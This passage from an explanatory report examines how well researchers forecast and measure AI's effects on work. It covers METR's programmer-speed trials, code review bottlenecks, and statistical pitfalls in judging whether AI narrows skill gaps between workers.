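An average forecast can also hide disagreement about direction. In a talk on forecasting research results, Vivalt describes one group that was sure programmes had positive effects, while researchers were very sure the programmes would not work. If half of the forecasters expect +0.2 SD and half expect −0.2, the average is zero, which nobody predicted, so the team should publish the full set of forecasts.

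### When forecasters share the same hype or gloom

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters but keeps the errors they share. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 experts to forecast the results of an experiment on what motivates effort, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better than others. But if 30 forecasters have absorbed the same publicity and all overestimate an effect by 0.2 SD, their average will also be 0.2 SD too high.

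Forecasters often share an optimistic bias. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, and the more confident ones were less accurate, though the average forecast still predicted the results quite well. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) finds the same optimism about AI in software and medicine, including in the forecasts that missed the 2025 slowdown among programmers. Microsoft advertised that its AI note-taking tool saved five minutes per patient visit, but a randomized trial with 238 physicians found no significant reduction in the time they spent on notes.

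Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered open questions about how AI interviewers would affect hiring. In their experiment with 70,000 job applicants, AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

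A wrong forecast is still useful as a record that the result contradicted what people believed, but it is less useful as a prior. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards zero and giving more weight to people with good track records. If past effects were about half as large as predicted, a forecast of +0.2 SD becomes +0.1 SD, and if the prior has a spread of 0.2 SD, the chance of a gain drops from 84% to 69%. Shrinking can't correct a forecast that has the wrong sign, so a team also needs forecasters with different interests, such as the vendor's staff and the workers who will use the tool.

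A forecast of zero effect is a useful check on all the other forecasts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts' predictions about text messages promoting vaccination with a model that predicted no effect for any message. Overall, it found that simple models did at least as well as the scientists in such comparisons.

In economics, AI forecasts have been more accurate than always predicting zero. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the registrations of studies whose results appeared after the models' cut-off dates. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Some of this error comes from noise in the studies themselves. For five of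 the six models, the 80% prediction intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results. But few of the effects were harmful and few of the forecasts predicted harm, so the test is stronger evidence that AI can predict the size of typical effects than that it can predict the sign of effects experts disagree about.

### What a 50% forecast commits anyone to

A forecaster who always gives a gain a 50% chance never favors the wrong direction, but her Brier score is 0.25 every time (lower is better). Someone who says 81% and is right 81% of the time averages 0.15, while someone who says 95% but is right only 60% of the time averages 0.36. When nobody knows the direction, 50% is the best forecast available, and a registered hypothesis would have concealed that uncertainty.

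A forecast can also be definite about the size of an effect without predicting its sign. Suppose two researchers both centre their forecasts on zero, one with a spread of 0.02 SD and the other with a spread of 0.5 SD. In a trial with a standard error of 0.1 SD, the first forecast implies about a one in 10,000 chance of an estimate at least 0.4 SD from zero in either direction, and the second implies a 43% chance. An estimate of −0.4 SD would therefore be strong evidence against the first researcher's theory but not against the second's. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe the net effect of AI on students' learning as "theoretically ambiguous" before reporting a gain of 0.25 SD. The word "ambiguous" fits either researcher's forecast, so teams that can't predict a direction should register a range as well as a probability.

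## Could the direction have been predicted? Evidence on programmers' speed

Researchers have run more experiments on how AI affects programmers' speed than on almost any other effect of AI at work. If they could predict the direction of any effect, it should have been this one. By early 2025 the prediction looked easy, because the best-known trials had all found that AI made programmers faster.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial from May and June 2022. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers online and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write a simple web server, for between $20 and $160 depending on speed. In each group, 35 people finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 56% (95%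 confidence interval 21% to 89%). Both groups estimated the increase in productivity at 35% on average, which was too low, because cutting the time from 161 minutes to 71 more than doubles the speed.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer then each gave a random subset of their developers early access to Copilot for ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and results varied between the companies. The study counted each pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review, as a completed task, so programmers who split their work into smaller pieces would seem to do more of it. The registry entry dates from October 2024,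 when the researchers were already presenting the study in *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), so it can't show whether they had expected a gain.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) lists further trials. At Google, 96 developers did a set task, and those with AI were 21% faster, though the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved programming problems 42% faster with Copilot.

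### The forecasts and the slowdown

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 developers in their 2025 trial had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and were paid $150 an hour. Based on the coin flip, they could use AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, but they didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

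Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. The researchers used the second forecast to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

- T is the time the task took.
- AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise.
- F is the forecast time without AI.
- α is a constant, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.
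- β is the effect of AI on the log scale, so the percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

The estimate of β was about 0.17, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval +2% to +39%). The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 in the other group. Without adjusting for this difference, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

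The researchers had also collected forecasts from outside experts, who received detailed information about the design and the projects and earned money for accuracy.

| Who | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
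| Measured result | +19% |

Chance in the assignment of tasks can't explain this gap, because even the developers' forecast, the least optimistic of the three, lies more than five standard errors from the result. After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

AI slowed the developers less on tasks where they expected it to save more time, and the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. They could rank tasks by how well AI suited them, but they misjudged where a saving turned into a loss.

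The forecasters had reasons to expect a slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers overestimated the AI, which may have led them to use it too much. They knew their own projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and in recorded sessions where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The experts knew how large the projects were and how experienced the developers were, but they couldn't know whether these factors would outweigh the time saved on writing code.

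This search for causes was exploratory, and such findings can be fragile. For example, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a speedup. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours' experience before the study. Adding that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

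### How firmly the trial established a slowdown

The slowdown held up in many checks within the trial. On tasks with usable screen recordings, for example, the researchers estimated a 25% slowdown from the length of the recordings and 24% from the times that developers reported. Other statistical models gave similar results. However, the lower end of the interval was only a 2% slowdown, and the interval became somewhat wider when the researchers accounted for chance in which developers took part.

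The trial's result also might not hold for other programmers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats the result as the sum of the average effect across all similar studies that researchers might run, this study's deviation from that average, and sampling error. Using several assumptions about how much studies differ, some taken from medical and economic trials, it estimates only a 66% to 79% chance that the average effect is a slowdown.

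A simplified calculation shows why. On the log scale, the estimate is about 0.17 with a standard error of 0.08. If gains and losses had seemed equally likely beforehand and sampling error were the only uncertainty, the chance of a slowdown would be about 99%. If true effects also varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total standard deviation would be √(0.08² + 0.25²), or 0.26, and the chance would fall to about 75%.

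A single trial can't show how much results vary between studies, so the 0.25 has to come from elsewhere, and medical trials may be a bad comparison. But leaving the variation out assumes it is zero, which is hard to defend when Peng and colleagues found a 56% reduction in the time taken to complete tasks and METR found a 19% increase. METR's trial is good evidence that forecasters were wrong about these developers, but much weaker evidence that early-2025 AI slowed programmers in general.

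### A second experiment that lost its most enthusiastic users

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports another METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI changed task time by an estimated −18% (95% interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and −4% (−15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero, so a two-sided test would not establish whether AI sped up or slowed down either group.

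METR wrote the first of these results as "a speedup of -18%", using a minus sign for time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" between the two experiments, but it had changed sign. Researchers could avoid such misreadings by reporting the change in time and stating in words whether the work took more or less time.

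The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. This and other changes affected the results in several ways:

1. **Some developers refused to take part.** The study required them to do about half of their tasks without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the most to lose, so the study missed many of them.
2. **Others withheld tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."
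3. **Lower pay probably made both problems worse.** METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the inconvenience. It also means that the tools weren't the only thing that changed between the two experiments.
4. **Some developers abandoned tasks after the coin flip.** One finished none of the tasks assigned to him without AI. If developers drop the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish without AI are easier on average, and AI looks slower than it is.
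5. **Some ran several AI agents at once.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task largely on its own, so the developer can work on something else meanwhile. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention and an hour of waiting, which she spends on another task. If she records 80 minutes, AI appears to slow her down by a third, and if she records 20, it appears to save two thirds of her time.

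Withholding tasks from a study can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, 60 of them take 11 hours each and 40 take 5, so AI cuts her total time by 14%. If she withholds half of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, a randomized study of the rest would show a saving of only 5%. If she withholds all 40, it would show a slowdown of 10%. Randomization still makes the comparison fair for the tasks she submits, but those tasks no longer represent her work as a whole. The same arithmetic applies when the programmers who gain most from AI don't join the study.

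METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the gain and that the data are only very weak evidence of its size. The direction of this bias depends on developers being right about which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial suggests they are, even though they overestimated the time savings. The bias from parallel agents is harder to judge because it depends on what each developer wrote down.

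The change among returning developers is more informative than either interval alone. On the log scale, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 0.37, with a standard error of 0.16. If we treat the two samples as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Refusals and withheld tasks would tend to hide such an improvement. The comparison is still imperfect because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have been the ones who worked best with AI.

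TFD's (2026) independent reanalysis of the second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had larger gains, and that the missing developers gained about as much as the one who gained most in the sample. Averaging these groups gives a saving of about 20%.

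TFD offers that last figure as an illustration of what selection could hide, not as a best guess. The reanalysis gives no confidence intervals, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation because higher thresholds tended to produce larger differences. The gap between 12% and 5% is therefore exploratory, although it agrees with the pattern in the first trial.

### Measuring speed when nobody wants to stop using AI

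METR listed six ways to continue, and most of them ease one problem but worsen another. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI, but they cost more and could cover less of a developer's normal work. Giving everyone the same fixed task would prevent developers from withholding tasks but make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it would also reduce withholding, but more people would refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because it would compare different people instead of tasks done by the same person.

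The other three options don't use a randomized comparison of people working with and without AI. METR could test AI agents by themselves, study records of how people use them, or ask people how much they gain. For example, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's sessions with a coding agent to look for an upper limit on productivity gains.

In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate refers to the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But the developers in the trial had also believed that AI was making them faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

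AI's effect on the value of people's work can differ from its effect on how long the work takes, because people change what they do when they have AI. METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, its effect on new tasks and its effect on the value of the work. Suppose AI barely speeds up a developer's usual repairs but lets her build a tool in two hours that would have taken 20 by hand. She is ten times as fast on that task but not ten times as productive, because without AI she would have thought the tool wasn't worth 20 hours. An experiment limited to her usual repairs would miss the tool's value, while one limited to tasks she chose with AI in mind would exaggerate it.

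METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot that avoided refusals to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is strong evidence that better models can speed people up a great deal on one task, but the pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

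### More code and slower review

The sign of the effect can also depend on which stage of software production researchers measure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't yet. If code output rose by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second, they would attribute the 20-percentage-point difference to AI. This assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because legal checks and purchasing take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to their growth, but the firms did not adopt AI at random.

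Chen and Stratton found that AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier assistants, which mainly suggested code, had smaller effects, and pull requests rose by a statistically insignificant 5%. That is well below the 26% that Cui and colleagues found, but Chen and Stratton measured how a firm's adoption affected all its programmers, including those who never used the tool. If 40% of a firm's programmers used an assistant and each completed 26% more tasks, the firm's total would rise by only about 10%.

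The extra code didn't lead to a comparable rise in finished work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms completed and found small increases that could be due to chance. For agents, they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, in which a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week and each pull request takes them one hour. If programmers with AI submit 123 pull requests a week instead of 100, but each takes 1.2 hours to review, the reviewers can approve only 83 a week, fewer than before the programmers sped up. Chen and Stratton did not find a fall in output, but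 the example shows how one could happen.

Data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams, show a similar pattern. According to *Vibe Coding*, individual gains persisted among 22,000 developers up to May 2026, while review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains. These figures have no comparison group, so other changes at the firms might explain part of them.

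AI might also save time now by producing code that is harder to change later. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without AI. Those who used AI took 30.7% less time at the median, although this comparison was not randomized. In the second phase, Borg and colleagues randomly assigned new participants to extend the resulting programs without AI or help from the original programmer. The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between participants who extended programs written with AI and those who extended programs written without it.

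The result is evidence against the fear that AI-assisted code is much harder to maintain, at least for a small application and one round of changes. But the experiment didn't test for equivalence, and it took place before most programmers used agents, which can write far more code than anyone reads closely.

METR's first trial would have suggested a gain if it had measured lines of code instead of time. Developers with AI wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Much larger increases are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this argument,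 which assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before.

### Separating tools, people, tasks and measures

Better tools probably explain most of the change between METR's two experiments. The same developers went from a measured slowdown to an apparent gain, and the 2026 pilot found a large difference between two models on the same task. But a later gain might partly reflect developers becoming slower without AI, and measuring how long they take with AI can't show whether their unaided skill has declined.

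The evidence that AI's effect depends on the developer is weaker. New developers in METR's second experiment gained less than returning ones, but the two estimates differ by only about one standard error. The effect differed much more between the 2022 freelancers and METR's developers, but the freelancers wrote a small program from scratch while METR's developers worked on large projects they knew well. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew how to do, which suggests that familiarity with the task matters regardless of the developer. Differences in people or tools aren't needed to reconcile Cui's 26% increase in pull requests with Chen and Stratton's uncertain effect on finished projects, because the two studies measured different outcomes.

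To separate these explanations, a team would have to vary them within one study. It could draw tasks at random from a project's list of pending work, so that developers couldn't withhold any, and assign each task to be done without AI, with preserved early-2025 tools or with current ones. Each developer would do some tasks in her own project and some in an unfamiliar project of similar size. The team would record how long she worked on each task, how long reviewers spent on it and how long someone else later needed to change the code. Comparing the old tools with the new ones would show the effect of better AI, and comparing the two projects would show the effect of familiarity.

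Judging by the precision of METR's first trial, the team would need about 540 tasks in each of the three conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% time saving between any two of them. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, about 1,600 tasks would cost nearly $500,000 in pay alone. Detecting a difference of similar size between the effects in familiar and unfamiliar projects would take about four times as many tasks.

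Refusals would remain the main threat. The team could reduce them by assigning fewer tasks to work without AI. In a study comparing only current tools with no AI, assigning one task in five to no AI instead of one in two would require 56% more tasks for the same precision. The extra tasks may be worthwhile if the most enthusiastic users then agree to take part.

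## Does AI narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers?

While the evidence on programmers' speed was changing direction, many people came to treat it as settled that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Three studies from 2023 did much to spread this view. They measured what people produced with AI, so they are evidence about skill compression, not about how people perform once AI is removed.

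### The early studies

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023. They included marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor so that both groups had the same interruption. Three professionals from the same occupation, who didn't know who had used AI, graded each piece from 1 to 7.

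On the second task, the AI group took 17 minutes on average instead of 27 and earned an average grade of 4.5 instead of 3.8. Those who had done badly on the first task raised their grades by one or two points, while those who had done well kept theirs. Both saved about ten minutes, so AI narrowed the gap in quality without helping weaker writers more on speed.

The gap probably narrowed because people handed in much the same text. A third of the AI group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who reported editing were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text. ChatGPT users earned no higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output did, so the editing doesn't seem to have helped.

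*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs. The agents received an AI assistant at different times, which allowed the same kind of comparison that Chen and Stratton made between firms. Across 5,172 agents, access to the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 working paper reported a 34% gain for novices.

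This was a staggered rollout, not a randomized trial, so the results depend on the assumption that agents with and without the assistant would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. That assumption matters most for novices, who improve quickly with or without AI. If teams with unusually promising recruits had received the assistant first, its estimated effect would have included some of those recruits' ordinary learning.

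Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks that suited AI, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. It also reports that consultants who had scored in the lower half of an initial assessment improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Harvard Business School, 2026) gives these gains as 31% and 11% in the published version of the study.

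Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, called this "skill levelling" in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He compared AI to the steam shovel, which made a miner's digging skill irrelevant. But he also described a task that the team had chosen because AI would get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60% to 70%.

As the last result illustrates, a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. If a stronger worker trusts a wrong AI answer and falls from 80 points to 60, while a weaker one stays at 40, the gap halves even though neither worker has improved.

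### Studies that found wider gaps or a different divide

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya access to business advice from an AI. According to Cruces and colleagues, the trial found no significant average effect on revenues and profits. But the advice helped entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly.

An entrepreneur has to decide which advice to follow and then carry it out, whereas Noy and Zhang's participants only had to submit a piece of writing. Weaker entrepreneurs may have been worse at telling good advice from bad. Comparing the two studies can't establish this, because the people, the AI and the outcomes all differed.

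*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI and inequality between workers. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap, in professional writing, advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, customer support and taxi driving. Three found that AI widened it, in entrepreneurship, investment analysis and debating. This split partly reflects which tasks researchers tend to study. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify more than 70% of the experiments in their review as using simple, well-defined tasks, where novices tend to gain more. They found mixed evidence about who benefits on complex tasks.

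Researchers can also miss a divide if they group people by the wrong characteristic. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. Those with ChatGPT did better on average in a later exam. Skill in using AI predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Students with little of it gained little or even did worse. Researchers who had compared only students with high and low grades could have concluded that AI had no effect on inequality.

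Observational studies have also found larger gains for experienced workers. Cruces and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained from AI and beginners hardly benefited. But experienced developers choose different projects and may choose different tools. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of expertise in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, was also observational. When experts and novices use a tool for their own work, differences in that work may explain a difference in their success.

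### A gap between education groups

Most of these studies compared people within one occupation, where employers have already screened out many weaker candidates. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, with different levels of education. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half. The researchers registered this cutoff in advance.

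Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to find the cause in a short report containing text, a table and a chart, and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Content counted for two thirds of the main score and writing for one third.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 SD higher. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 SD and the more educated group's by 0.83 SD. This narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.41 SD (95% interval roughly 0.17 to 0.65), leaving a gap of 0.14 SD. The trial gives strong evidence that the gap narrowed but doesn't show that it closed. The interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD, and the upper end is more than half of the original gap.

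The conversations with the assistant suggest why a gap might remain. More and less educated participants both sent about three messages on average and asked for help with a similar share of the task. But the more educated more often began with a highly specific request, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to copy the assistant's text in full. This part of the analysis was not randomized, so it can't show that better prompts caused better answers.

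A UK study by Matthias Haslberger and colleagues, which Cruces and colleagues also cite, found no difference between education groups even without AI, so there was no gap for AI to narrow. A team that wants to test whether AI narrows a gap should therefore check in a pilot that the groups perform differently on its task without AI.

### How the scale can decide the answer

Suppose that a weaker worker answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly and a stronger one answers 80. With AI, they answer 60 and 90. The weaker worker has gained 20 points and the stronger one 10, so the gap has narrowed from 40 points to 30. The same answers look different on other scales:

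| Measure | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 → 60 | 80 → 90 | Narrows from 40 points to 30 |
| Errors | 60 → 40 | 20 → 10 | Widens from 3 times as many errors to 4 times |
| Correct answers per error | 0.67 → 1.5 | 4 → 9 | Stays the same, at a ratio of 6 |

An employer who benefits from each correct answer should measure the gain in points. A law firm that has to find and fix each mistake may care more about the reduction in errors, and the stronger worker cuts errors by half while the weaker worker cuts them by only a third.

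Percentage gains can exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap, because weaker workers start from a smaller base. If one support agent resolves two issues an hour and another resolves four, and AI lets each resolve one more, the weaker agent gains 50% and the stronger 25%, but the gap is still two issues an hour. Among the consultants, the lower half gained 43% and the upper half 17%, so the gap in points narrowed only if the upper half's starting score was less than about 2.5 times the lower half's (43/17). That is likely within one firm, but readers can't confirm it from the percentages alone.

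In the Argentine experiment, the gap narrowed whether measured in percentage points or in odds, but by different amounts. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated group and 64.7% of the more educated group identified the cause of the problem. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did. The gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 4, a reduction of nearly three quarters. The more educated group's odds of identifying the cause were 87% higher than the less educated group's without AI and 40% higher with it, a reduction of about half.

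### Regression to the mean

A test score reflects luck as well as skill. On average, people with very low scores were unlucky and people with very high scores were lucky, so when they take another test, the low scorers tend to rise and the high scorers to fall, even if nothing about them has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Comparing workers' scores before and after they start using AI can make a widening gap look like a narrowing one. Suppose two workers score 40 and 80 on a first test without AI, then 60 and 90 on a second test with it. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 30. If they would have scored 50 and 75 on the second test without AI, the gap would have fallen further, to 25. AI therefore widened the gap by 5 points, because it raised the weaker worker's score by 10 and the stronger worker's by 15.

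This is a problem for the original figures for the consultants, because they compare people with their own earlier scores. Suppose that scores average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that two tests taken without AI correlate at 0.7. The lower half would average about 3.8 on the first test and the upper half 6.2. Without AI, they would average about 4.2 and 5.8 on the second test. If AI added 1.4 points to everyone's second score, the lower half would reach 5.6, which is 46% above its first score, and the upper half would reach 7.2, which is 17% above. An AI that helped everyone equally could therefore produce nearly the reported 43% and 17%.

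These scores are invented, and they don't show that regression to the mean explains the real result. A reader of One Useful Thing proposed checking this by splitting the consultants who worked without AI into the same two halves and seeing whether the lower half improved anyway.

In Noy and Zhang's control group, a one-point difference on the first task predicted a difference of 0.41 points on the second. With AI, it predicted a difference of 0.14 points. Two writers who got a 2 and a 6 from the same grader on the first task would be about 1.7 points apart on the second without AI and 0.6 with it. The gap would shrink by 3.4 points with AI, but about 2.3 points of that reduction would have happened anyway, so looking only at the AI group could overstate AI's effect. AI removed the other 1.1 points, which is two thirds of the gap that would have remained without it.

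Part of the luck came from the graders, whose grades for the same piece correlated at only 0.44. In an early version of the paper, Noy and Zhang (2023) averaged the three grades for each piece, which removes some of that noise. A one-point difference on the first task then predicted a difference on the second of 0.49 points without AI and 0.25 with it, so AI erased about half of the lasting gap instead of two thirds. AI narrowed the gap either way, but the estimated size of the effect depends on how well the first task measures skill.

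Sorting people by education or years of experience avoids most of this problem, because neither depends on how lucky someone was on a particular day. This is one reason to trust the narrowing that Cruces and colleagues found.

### A cap on the scores

Suppose AI improves everyone's work by 30 points on a scale that stops at 100. The weaker worker's score rises from 40 to 70. The stronger worker's score would rise from 80 to 110, but it is recorded as 100. The recorded gap falls from 40 points to 30 only because of the cap.

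A cap can have this effect even when group averages are well below it. If some members of the stronger group reach the maximum score, the scale records only part of their gains, which lowers the group's measured average gain. Researchers therefore need to report how many people in each group reached the maximum, as well as the averages.

In the Argentine experiment, among participants with AI, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10. The cap of 10 may therefore have hidden more of the gains in the more educated group, but it can't plausibly explain the whole narrowing of 0.41 SD. For that, the more educated top scorers would have had to deserve scores almost 2 SD higher on average (0.41/0.21), even if the less educated top scorers deserved no more than they received.

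Another check used a measure with no maximum score. An independent researcher, who didn't know which participants had used AI, had an AI model compare answers in pairs. He converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which each win raises a player's rating. The gap between education groups still narrowed significantly.

The cap on scores probably mattered little in Noy and Zhang's study as well. They estimate that a writer who scored 6 out of 7 on the first task would average a little under 5 on the second, with or without AI. Some writers may have reached the top score, but AI still had room to raise the typical strong writer's score.

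### What to register

A team can rule out most of these problems before the trial, without predicting whether the gap will narrow or widen:

1. **A separate baseline test.** The team uses one test to sort people into stronger and weaker groups, and a second test, also before anyone gets AI, to measure where each group starts. Good or bad luck on the first test then no longer distorts the starting point. In the invented example of the consultants, the two halves would start at 4.2 and 5.8 instead of 3.8 and 6.2, and the equal gains of 1.4 points would be visible.
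2. **An uncapped measure.** The team can count tasks completed in a fixed time, or have graders compare pieces in pairs. If it has to use a capped scale, it can run a pilot with AI and add harder questions until few people reach the maximum. Pilots without AI aren't enough, because a test that is hard for unaided workers may be easy for those with AI.
3. **A comparison with the control group's own change.** The team commits to subtracting the change among people without AI, separately for stronger and weaker workers. A narrowing in the AI group alone doesn't count as compression.
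4. **One scale.** The team states whether it will judge the gap by points, percentages or errors, and why that scale matters to the people who will use the result.

With a continuous baseline score, the main analysis can be a single regression:

Y = a + bB + cD + d(D × B) + e

- Y is the score at the end of the trial.
- B is the baseline score, measured from the average.
- D is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others.
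- a is the average final score without AI for someone with an average baseline.
- b is how much of a one-point baseline advantage remains without AI.
- c is the effect of AI on someone with an average baseline.
- d is the change that AI makes to b.
- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

When b is positive, a negative d means that AI narrowed the gap, and a positive d means that AI widened it. A two-sided test of d can detect either change, so the direction doesn't have to be predicted. Noy and Zhang's estimates were about 0.41 for b and −0.27 for d, with a 95% interval for d of −0.41 to −0.14. If b + d were below zero, the weaker workers would have overtaken the stronger ones. A negative d doesn't show that stronger workers did worse with AI. Showing that requires the tests for crossing effects.

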